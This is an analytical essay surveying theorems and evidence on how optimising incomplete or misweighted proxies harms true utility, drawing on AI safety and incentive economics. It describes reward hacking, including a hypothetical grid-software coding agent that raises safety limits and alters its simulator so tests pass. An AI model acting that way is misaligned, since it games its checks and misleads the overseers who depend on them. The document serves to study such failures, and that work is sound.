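I don't think this objection shows a mistake in Theorem 2. The theorem concludes that utility falls below any level we choose, so it has to exclude utility functions that have a lower bound. But the objection does show that unlimited loss is the wrong test for whether leaving out a value does harm.

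### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions, which differ in what they compare the final outcome with.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible outcome that maximises true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, a program that maximises the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their floors. So if Minimal Balance holds, the program never reaches an outcome that maximises true utility.

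Neth supports the condition with a comparison to bargaining, in which each attribute is a person with a claim on the same resources and the proxy represents only some of these people. A fair settlement would be unlikely to give nothing to everyone the proxy leaves out.

Minimal Balance guarantees some loss, but the loss may be tiny. Suppose the designers of the recommender system also value the colour of its buttons, with a weight of 0.01 compared with 1 for the other attributes. If colour uses resources in the same way as the others, the best outcome includes a little of it, so a proxy that omits only colour satisfies Minimal Balance. But the omission lowers true utility by only 0.00025, from a maximum of about 20.

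Minimal Balance also doesn't imply that optimisation makes things worse than they were, but *Actual Balance* does. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and the starting state is better than every feasible outcome in which that attribute is at its floor. Maximising the proxy sends the attribute to its floor, so the outcome must be worse than the starting state.

Neth gives the example of an academic department that counts publications. The department might improve its research by publishing more papers of slightly less significance. But if papers with no significance would leave it worse off than it is now, however many it published, then Actual Balance holds and maximising the count will eventually do harm. Neth compares this to Chesterton's Fence, the principle that you should not remove a fence until you know why somebody built it.

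In the example of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds wherever the person starts, because the best outcome includes some beauty. Of the two starting points in the last section, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where maximising happiness alone does harm, but fails at (2, 2), where doing so helps.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm, but not necessary. The recommender system that starts at 16 does not satisfy it, because an outcome with no diversity or an outcome with no well-being can be worth as much as 17.3 if the other three attributes are high. The two-attribute proxy still reduces true utility to 14.1, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero.

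A weaker condition would cover this case, namely that the start is better than every feasible outcome in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their floors. With diversity and well-being both at zero, the best possible total is 14.1, which is less than the starting total of 16. Actual Balance is stricter because it requires the loss of a single attribute to outweigh anything the others could gain. A system that started at 18 would satisfy Actual Balance, and even a proxy that omitted only one attribute would then make things worse.

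The same incomplete proxy can therefore improve a system that starts out badly run and damage one that starts out well run, because the well-run system has more of the omitted values to lose.

Both conditions also assume less about utility than compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on how true utility ranks outcomes, and Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, so someone who doubts that values come in numerical amounts can still accept either condition.

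A designer deciding whether to look for a missing value, however, needs to know how much utility leaving it out could lose. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the gap in utility between the best feasible outcome and the one that maximising the proxy produces, and *actual proxy loss* as the gap between the start and that outcome. For the two-attribute recommender starting at 16, the ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 1.9. With three attributes, the ideal loss is 2.7 but the actual loss is −1.3, which is a gain. It would be worth giving up as much utility as the ideal loss to find out the designers' true utility and maximise that instead.

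### Can the program separate the things people value?

Theorem 1 assumes that a program can lower one attribute and use the freed resources to raise another. Real agents may not have this much control. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about AI safety, asked on the Alignment Forum whether anyone could prove that Goodhart's law is unavoidable. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A commenter summarized Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in reply, but called its result "pretty obvious" and doubted that it settles whether Goodhart's law will be disastrous in practice.

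The commenter's main objection is that many things people value are correlated across the outcomes an agent can realistically bring about. Only a very capable AI could raise one without raising the others. A proxy can therefore be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, although the room for error shrinks as capability grows. The commenter also expects more capable systems to learn human preferences more accurately. On this view, the danger depends on whether the proxy's errors shrink faster than the room for error.

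This challenges one step in the proof. A program chooses actions rather than attribute levels, and it may have no action that lowers an omitted attribute and frees resources for an included one. Suppose the recommender system's choices move engagement quality and well-being together, with well-being always 2 points higher. Maximising revenue plus engagement then gives 8.1 for revenue, 3.0 for engagement, 5.0 for well-being and 0 for diversity. The total is 16.2, slightly higher than at the start.

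The protection is partial, since diversity still falls to zero. It is also temporary if the program keeps improving. Once the program finds a way to raise engagement without raising well-being, it can reach the outcome worth 14.1.

A related objection is that the model assumes trade-offs everywhere. In the model, every attribute uses up resources, so a program with none to spare can gain in one attribute only by giving up some of another. In practice, many changes improve several things at once. For example, a courier who services the bicycle's brakes can ride both faster and more safely. The model describes what happens if trade-offs are unavoidable, but it is not evidence that they are.

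But Theorem 1 requires a trade-off only where the program ends up. A courier paid for speed will service the brakes, because that makes deliveries faster. The courier still has to decide how fast to take each corner, where more speed means less safety. Improvements that help everything only postpone the harm, unless they continue to the proxy's maximum.

A program leaves an omitted attribute at whatever level is most useful for raising the proxy. If increasing the attribute always helps the proxy, the attribute ends up high. It ends up at the floor in the special case where it uses resources and contributes nothing to the proxy. I find this part of the theorem the most convincing, and it doesn't require every pair of values to conflict.

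### Harm from capable optimisation without a trade-off assumption

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later reached a similar conclusion without dividing value into attributes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they consider a proxy that scores outcomes and carries only limited information about what the designer wants. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

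They compare the result with the best an agent could do knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold. This threshold is no higher than the baseline, but higher than the value a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal.

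Under their assumptions, a proxy that keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold needs an enormous amount of information. Identifying one safe outcome isn't enough, because the agent may be unable to bring it about. If an agent could bring about any particular outcome in only one out of a million environments, the designer would need to identify roughly a million safe outcomes to have a good chance that at least one was attainable.

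One of Marklund and colleagues' examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. The proxy leaves out the protection that the shutdowns provided.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, however similar. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into clusters whose members have the same value, but the clusters are still independent. Independence is almost the opposite of the commenter's assumption that good things tend to come together. If values are correlated across clusters, a designer may need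 much less information than their bound suggests.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited proxy can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In this version, the agent is rewarded for a higher proxy score but penalised for moving away from the baseline behaviour. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure will together beat the baseline, as long as some of the equally promising baseline policies can turn out better than others.

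The recommender system behaves the same way. On the route in the table, every stopping point with a proxy score between 6 and 14 is better than the start, and the best is at 10. But the proxy score rises steadily, so the designers can't use it to tell when to stop.

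## What has been proved about getting the weights wrong?

If a designer puts every attribute that matters into the proxy, the omission theorems no longer apply, but the agent can still make bad trades. Cross and colleagues adapted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to find out how bad those trades can get, and found that it depends on the shape of the trade-off frontier.

### Where a complete proxy can lead

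In the adapted model, true utility, *U*, is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. Training guarantees only that the agent maximises some tradeoff proxy, *V*, which rises with the same attributes but may trade them off at different rates. The feasible combinations of attributes form a bounded set.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if growing optimisation pressure eventually brings expected true utility to η or below, whatever the starting point or the agent's search method. Since η can be any level below the best, the label also covers mild losses.

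Their Theorem 6.1 states that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less.

One direction has a short proof. An agent that maximises *V* must end on the frontier, because anywhere else it could increase *V* by raising one attribute without lowering another. So if every frontier point has true utility above η, no tradeoff proxy can bring true utility down to η.

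For the converse, Cross and colleagues show how to build a proxy for any frontier point that scores highest there and nowhere else. No other feasible outcome has at least as much of every attribute as this point, so with two attributes, the quadrant above and to the right of it contains no other feasible outcome. They draw a curve through the point that stays close to the quadrant's edges, like a slightly opened letter L, and touches no other feasible outcome. They then choose *V* so that every point on the curve has the same score and everything below it scores less.

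Their restaurant agent, whose proxy rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction, is an example of what this allows. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the frontier runs from a few excellent meals to many terrible ones. For example, suppose neither attribute can fall below zero, their squares can add up to at most 100, and the owner values a point of each equally.

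| Proxy | Meals | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| meals + satisfaction (correct) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 × meals + satisfaction | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 × meals + satisfaction | 9.95 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| meals + satisfaction² / 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| meals alone (satisfaction omitted) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the weight on meals is doubled, the owner loses only 5%. The proxy with the squared term does as much harm as omitting satisfaction, even though it rises whenever satisfaction rises. The agent never starts buying better ingredients because the first few points of satisfaction add almost nothing to the square. No weighted sum with positive weights makes the agent give up satisfaction completely in this restaurant. The theorem therefore covers proxies with the wrong shape as well as those with the wrong weights, but in this example only a proxy with the wrong shape produces the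 worst result.

The lowest point on this frontier is worth 10, so no complete proxy can do worse than that, even though the agent could serve nothing at all. Corollary 6.1 describes when a complete proxy can cause total catastrophe, meaning the lowest true utility that is feasible. For this to happen under some choice of *U* and *V*, the feasible set must contain a point that neither dominates any other point nor has another point dominating it. (One point dominates another if it has at least as much of every attribute and more of at least one.)

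Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with such points at its top-left and bottom-right corners. People like the top-left corner best and the bottom-right corner least, and the proxy reverses this ranking. They call the required shape "possible, but not terribly natural". The restaurant example suggests why, since an agent that serves ten points' worth of terrible meals could also serve five points' worth, which would be worse, so the outcome on the frontier is not the worst one available. The same is true wherever an agent can do less.

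In their view, "sturdy" feasible sets, in which no tradeoff proxy does harm, are just as unnatural. A set would be sturdy if, for example, the fastest way to ride a bicycle were also the safest.

### Every incomplete proxy, but only some complete ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their conditions, every incomplete proxy leads to disaster if the floors are low enough. Theorem 6.1 shows only that *some* complete proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier. Many other complete proxies do little harm, and true utility, which counts as a tradeoff proxy, does none. A designer who knows that a value is missing can therefore predict what will happen to it. Knowing that the weights are wrong is much less informative without knowing how wrong they are and what the frontier looks like.

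The theorem also doesn't establish how likely a bad proxy is. Calculating that would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. An obvious choice would favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross's informal account of the work, the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

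The agent is guaranteed to end on the frontier, but the owner can still end up worse off than at the start. A restaurant that starts with 6 points each for meals and satisfaction is inside the frontier and worth 12 to the owner. Moving it to the frontier at 10 points for meals and 0 for satisfaction removes the waste but lowers its worth to 10.

At least in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete proxy also leads to the Pareto frontier, because the agent uses every available resource and nobody can then raise one attribute without lowering another. The guarantee makes a difference only when an omitted attribute can fall without freeing any resources. Suppose that switching on a bicycle's lights takes a courier no time or effort. A courier paid only for speed may or may not switch them on, but one who also earns something for safety will.

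Together, the two results imply that the worst complete proxy is at least as harmful as the worst incomplete one, because an incomplete proxy leads to a point on the frontier and some complete proxy leads to the same point. A complete proxy can also be more harmful than a particular omission. Suppose the relief camp must spend at least 0.01% of its budget on each good. Omitting water from the otherwise correct formula loses the equivalent of 74% of the budget. A proxy that counts 3 for each dollar spent on food, 2 for shelter and 1 for water includes every good, but the program puts nearly all the money into food and loses the equivalent of 97%.

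Small errors in the weights are much safer, because the loss cannot exceed the range of the difference between the proxy and true utility. If both are weighted sums of the same attributes, the loss is therefore at most

Σ (error in the weight) × (range of the attribute)

In the restaurant, weights of 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 1 could cost at most 2 points. They actually cost 0.07.

Cross argues that, for value functions in general, a limit on the largest difference between the proxy and true utility over all outcomes would exclude the most harmful proxies. Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a change confined to a few outcomes can greatly increase the largest difference. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains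 crash.

That worry is serious for a reward learned from examples, but less so for a written formula with a slightly wrong weight, where the error grows steadily with the attribute, without isolated spikes. But the formula has to be complete, and Cross admits that the restaurant's is not. An agent that cared only about meals and satisfaction might fund a robbery of a richer restaurant.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

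Theorem 6.1 does not cover spurious terms, because true utility does not rise with them. An agent that pursues one can leave the frontier, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example in which the agent gets the worst possible result.

The environment has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no points, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. If it succeeds, it moves to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can move on to the goal, where it receives *M* points and returns to the common state, or stay and lose another point.

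Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. For every 100 turns in the common state, an agent that always moves on spends an average of one turn at the step and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 turns, or 0.97 per turn, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays at the step earns −1 per turn, the worst possible.

Now suppose the designer rewards reaching the step, as encouragement.

| Proxy reward at the step | Proxy average if the agent moves on | Proxy average if it stays | True average of the better-scoring policy |
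|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |

If the reward for the step exceeds ε*M*/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here, the agent stays and never reaches the goal again. Below that threshold, the error does no harm. The threshold depends on how rarely the agent can return to the goal. With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values used for the paper's diagram, the threshold is 1.25, so even a bonus of *M*/20 would be harmless.

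This result is consistent with the bound on small errors because the error here is large relative to what the agent can earn. Changing the reward at the step from −1 to 1 is an error of 2 points, and the designer loses 1.97 points per turn as a result. Two points is small compared with the 100 points for the goal, but the agent reaches the goal so rarely that even the best policy averages less than 1 point per turn. When judging whether a bonus is small, a designer should compare it with what the agent can earn per turn, not with the reward for the goal.

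The paper's first theorem about this environment concerns proxies that mix the true reward with *value*, a measure of how much future reward a state leads to. If the share of value in the mixture is above some fixed minimum, however small, the agent gets stuck at the step when *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example above, a share of just over 2% is enough. This result is again about what can happen, because it shows that for any degree of confusion between means and ends, some version of this environment makes that confusion disastrous.

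This confusion is easy to avoid in chess. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning* that a designer can reward wins, penalise losses and give nothing for keeping the queen. The confusion is harder to avoid when an algorithm learns the reward from people's choices. A common method is to show people two short stretches of behaviour and assume that they pick the one with more reward within it. But people also consider what each stretch might lead to.

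*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that, if people compare single moves in this way and the data are unlimited, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the example, the learned reward would be 97 points higher for the step than for the common state, and 99 points higher for the goal than for the common state. The agent would stay at the step even if the true reward for the goal were as low as 1.02.

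The result about learned rewards holds for other environments, but the paper proves severe harm only for this three-state one. It identifies two features that should make other environments vulnerable to such harm. The agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can easily remain in states that lead to high reward but give little themselves. One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose learned reward favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist may earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

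### Why almost any error can be exploited

The results so far concern what an agent does once it has maximised the proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether raising the proxy can ever lower true reward before the proxy reaches its maximum. They call two reward functions *hackable* if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) can score higher than another on the first function but lower on the second. Otherwise, the functions are *unhackable*.

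Their main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A constant reward gives the agent nothing to optimise, so a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward.

The reason is that a policy's expected reward is linear in its *visit counts*, the number of times it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

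expected reward = Σ (reward for an action in a state) × (visit count)

If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, policies with equal expected reward lie on a plane. Another reward function has its own planes. Unless the two sets of planes are parallel, they cross, and between them is a wedge in which one reward rises while the other falls. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so some always lie in the wedge. A smaller error in the weights narrows the wedge but never closes it.

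The courier example shows how randomising creates the problem. The owner's true utility is speed + 2 × safety. Suppose the shop pays for speed + safety.

| Riding style | True utility | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always brisk | 21 | 14 |
| Always cautious | 20 | 11 |
| Always reckless | 12 | 11 |
| Reckless on 90% of trips, brisk on 10% | 12.9 | 11.3 |

Among the three pure styles, one that pays more never has lower true utility, so the formula is unhackable. Once couriers can mix styles, a cautious courier can earn slightly more by switching to the mostly reckless mixture, and the owner loses 7.1 points. Brisk riding still pays best, so a courier who maximises pay does what the owner wants. The danger is that a courier raises their pay only a little and stops at the mixture.

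Skalse and colleagues prove that the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy contains a solid region, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only one of these sets.

If the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they did, every reward that was not constant would rank the policies in one order or its reverse, so no proxy could ignore only some of the distinctions between them.

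Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The rewards below are for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| Error in the proxy | True rewards | Proxy rewards | Comparison the proxy gets backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the kitchen | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| Omits the bedroom and kitchen | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic against bedroom and kitchen |
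| Treats all rooms as equal | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| Treats all rooms as equal | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom against kitchen |

Some omissions and some wrong weights are safe here, and others are not. But all four proxies are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. A designer therefore can't use hackability to tell which kind of error is worse.

It also doesn't account for the size of the loss. If every reward in the proxy is within δ of the correct one, raising the proxy can lower expected true reward by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. The bound holds because the discounted visit counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2 on a scale where earning 1 point at every step would be worth 100, so a designer could reasonably use the proxy even though it is hackable.

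Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The second half doesn't follow for a proxy whose errors are this small everywhere. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. They suggest counting a reversal only if it lowers true reward by more than a set amount. A proxy with slightly wrong weights could then pass, while one that omits a value would fail if the agent could exploit the omission in a way that lowers true reward by more than that amount.

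## What does the economics of incentives say about unrewarded and under-rewarded work?

The theorems in the last two sections assume a fixed proxy and an agent that maximizes it. An employer who pays for performance also chooses how much pay to tie to each measure. Economists have worked out how that choice should change when a contract leaves out part of the job.

### Paying for one task when another has no measure

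In Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results, and some tasks have no measure. A worker on a fixed wage still makes some effort, because people enjoy working up to a point. Beyond that point, effort becomes burdensome. Two tasks are *substitutes* if working harder on one makes effort on the other more burdensome, for example because both take up the same hours.

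Suppose the bicycle shop can measure speed but not safety. A unit of effort raises either attribute by one point, and the owner still values a point of safety twice as much as a point of speed. Let *s* be the effort on safety that a courier drops for each extra unit of effort on speed. If the measure of speed is exact, the best bonus for a point of speed is

bonus = 1 − 2*s*

This is the value of the speed minus the value of the safety it displaces. If *s* is zero, the owner should pay the full value of 1. The bonus falls to 0.5 at *s* = 0.25 and to zero at *s* = 0.5, even though the shop measures speed perfectly and the owner wants more of it. If work on speed makes safe riding easier, as servicing the brakes does, *s* is negative and the owner should pay more than the speed is worth.

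Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the bonus on the measurable task is

α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how fast the cost of another unit of effort on each task rises as the worker does more of that task, and *C*₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the cost of another unit on the other. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the *s* of the courier example. If the measure is noisy (σ² is its variance) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*), the denominator is larger and the bonus is smaller.

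Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Critics argued that a fixed salary would be better than a bonus for the part of teaching that tests measure, and the model shows when they are right.

Home remodelling is an extreme case. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder's cost depends only on total hours, and attention to detail is indispensable, like water in the relief camp, so a job done without it is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all the builder's effort to punctuality and makes the job worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder works for as long as the work is pleasant and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the owner can just ask for a sensible mix. Holmstrom and Milgrom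 prove that the best contract of this kind has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The harm from an omission therefore depends on how heavily the remaining terms are weighted. An owner who cannot measure safety can still protect it by paying less for speed than it is worth, and paying its full value would be a mistake. But to set the right bonus, the owner has to know that it leaves out safety and how strongly safety competes with speed.

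Another way to protect an unmeasured value is to let the agent own it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned stores typically receive no explicit incentives. A franchisee who neglects the store loses some of its resale value, but a manager does not, so a large sales bonus for managers would be riskier for the company.

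### A measure that covers everything in the wrong proportions

George Baker (1992, 2002) and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) studied performance measures that weight tasks in different proportions from their true value. The simplest version has two tasks and no risk. The vector *f* lists the true value of a unit of effort on each task, and *g* lists the points the measure gives for that unit. The worker chooses efforts *e* at a cost of ½|*e*|² and is paid *b* per point.

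1. The worker maximises *b*(*g*·*e*) − ½|*e*|², and so chooses *e* = *bg*.
2. The joint payoff, which is the value produced minus the cost of effort, is *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|².
3. The best bonus is *b* = (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|², which gives a payoff of (*f*·*g*)²/(2|*g*|²).
4. A perfect measure, *g* = *f*, gives ½|*f*|².

Dividing the third result by the fourth gives the share of the best payoff that the measure can capture:

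share = (*f*·*g*)² / (|*f*|²|*g*|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between *f* and *g*. The employer can adjust the bonus to compensate for the length of *g*, but not for its direction.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the tasks compete, so that each extra unit of paid effort on one task displaces half a unit of effort on the other. Both changes are measured from the effort levels under a fixed wage.

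| True values *f* | Measure *g* | Error | Share captured, independent tasks | Share captured, competing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1, 0) | Second task omitted | 36% | 8% |
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | Weights reversed | 92% | 78% |
| (4, 1) | (1, 0) | Second task omitted | 94% | 94% |
| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | Weights reversed | 22% | 0% |

As on the farm, a wrong weight can do much more harm than an omission. When tasks are independent, omitting a task loses its share of the sum of squared values, which is 16/25 in the first row but only 1/17 in the third. Reversing the weights does little harm when the values are similar but great harm when they are far apart, because the worker then spends most of the effort on the task that matters least.

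These figures assume that the employer knows how distorted the measure is and sets the bonus accordingly. In the last row, with independent tasks, the best bonus is about 0.47 per point. An employer who trusted the weights and paid 1 per point would get a payoff of −0.5, which is worse than paying no bonus. The best possible payoff is 8.5. By contrast, an employer who has omitted the second task does best to pay the first task's full value if the tasks are independent.

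In Baker's model, an employer who sets the right bonus does no worse than with a fixed wage, even if the performance measure is terrible, because the bonus can be zero. When the measure fits poorly, the employer can lower the bonus and so reduce the optimisation pressure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's program does more harm because it maximises its proxy however badly the proxy fits.

### Doctors and factory workers

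In 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets. Up to a quarter of their income depended on 146 indicators. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) examined whether doctors neglected the care the scheme left out. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme paid for. For each activity, they projected the 2000–03 trend forward and compared it with what the practices recorded.

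In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose above their trends, while the unpaid ones overall stayed close to theirs. By the third year, only 14 of the paid activities were still above trend. Unpaid measurements, such as blood tests, had fallen 5.6 percentage points below trend as a group. Unpaid prescribing was also below trend overall, though results varied widely between activities.

The neglected activities still improved, but more slowly than before. For example, practices recorded the cholesterol of 31% of patients with peripheral arterial disease in 2002–03 and 54% in 2006–07, but would have reached 64% if the earlier trend had continued. Some of that shortfall may have nothing to do with pay. The scheme started everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and six of the paid activities also finished below their projections. Perhaps the rapid improvement of the early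 2000s could not have lasted.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The median paid indicator was 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 after three. The median for activities the scheme never paid for was 1.9 points below trend after three years. This figure comes from the same 19 activities Doran and colleagues studied, so it isn't independent evidence of neglect.

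Removing a payment had a much larger effect than never offering one. Among 31 indicators that lost their funding, the median was 12.8 points below trend three years later. Ho and colleagues warn that a drop in care is hard to distinguish from a drop in recording, and some doctors may have kept providing the care but stopped recording it. If so, the payments had partly bought record-keeping, and the indicators also mismeasured care.

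The scheme's weights were also questionable. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (2012) compared the payments for 28 clinical indicators with published estimates of the lives and healthy years that each kind of care could save, and found no relation between them. This establishes that the scheme misweighted the indicators, but not how much health was lost as a result.

A factory experiment gives cleaner evidence about omission because the researchers could compare the same workers with and without a bonus. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers at five Chinese firms who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts for navigation devices. The firms counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of it, without recording who had made which item. The researchers secretly had every item checked. Each worker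 spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus for output above an hourly target and another with only a letter of encouragement.

| Workers' usual pay | Effect of the bonus on output | Effect on the defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No significant change |

The increase in defects looks smaller in absolute terms. On average, workers made 1.2% of the possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, an increase of a third. The 72.4% estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. A quarter of the hours had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to each rate before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number does not affect their results.

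The number of defect-free items still rose. If each item offers one chance of a mistake, the averages imply that workers made about 25 extra items for every extra defect. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm would then lose money only if a defect cost it more than it earned on about 25 good items. That seems unlikely for clocks but would be plausible for aircraft parts.

The published version of the study (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) also finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on an hourly wage. The researchers attribute this to piece rates already giving the other workers a reason to favour quantity, so that a further bonus changed little. If they are right, a test of an incomplete reward on an agent that has long pursued a similar one may show no harm, because most of the harm has already happened. But the two groups did different jobs in different factories,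 so something other than pay may explain the difference.

The wider evidence is mixed. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* describes a company where productivity rose but the quality of its installations fell. But Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved the rewarded results without harming the others. They suggest that many studies find little trade-off because workers know that someone is watching the unrewarded part of their job and may hold poor work against them later. These workers therefore have an incentive to maintain quality even though their contract omits it.

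### Carrying the model over to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among *N* dimensions of quality, of which an evaluation covers only *K*. The agent acts as if each dimension had an effective weight, a blend of its weight in the evaluation, *r*, and its true weight, *w*. Their *distortion index* divides the effective weight by the true one:

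*D* = λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ) for a dimension that the evaluation covers

*D* = 1 − λ for a dimension that it omits

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The designer's own objective, which the agent has partly absorbed, drives the rest. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into the omitted dimensions than it should, and generally less. Unlike an employer, a designer can often calculate *r* directly from the evaluating model, so Wang and Huang propose using the index to predict neglect before deployment.

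In this model, omitting a value is the limit of shrinking its weight. As *r* approaches zero, *D* approaches 1 − λ without a jump. The loss at that limit depends on λ. If the relief camp's evaluation omits water but weights food and shelter correctly, the loss equals about 3% of the budget at λ = 0.5 and 50% at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 the camp loses everything, as it did when the proxy was the program's only objective.

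So a lot depends on λ, which is hard to measure. Wang and Huang suggest comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a model that has learned in training to pad its answers will probably keep padding them when nobody is scoring, and the comparison would then make λ look close to zero when it isn't.

With a fixed budget, only relative weights matter, so a dimension can get too little effort even when its index *D* is above 1. Wang and Huang conclude that such a dimension always gets too much. Suppose three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5, and the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Effort is then proportional to the square of the index, so the first dimension gets 7% of the budget when it should get a third. Designers should compare the indices with one another instead of with 1.

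Wang and Huang claim that the problem gets worse without limit as agents acquire more tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, because the agent can pass results between them incorrectly. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

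This assumes that a constant fraction of pairs interact. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up. Counting dimensions also gives them equal weight, although many of the unchecked pairs may hardly matter.

Even where coverage does shrink, distortion need not increase. If nobody evaluates an agent's work, the agent's effective weights are (1 − λ)*w* on every dimension, so they are in the right proportions. The table gives the loss in true utility in two cases, assuming equally valuable dimensions, square-root returns and λ = 0.5.

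| Share of dimensions covered | Loss if each covered dimension keeps its true weight | Loss if the covered dimensions share the whole reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

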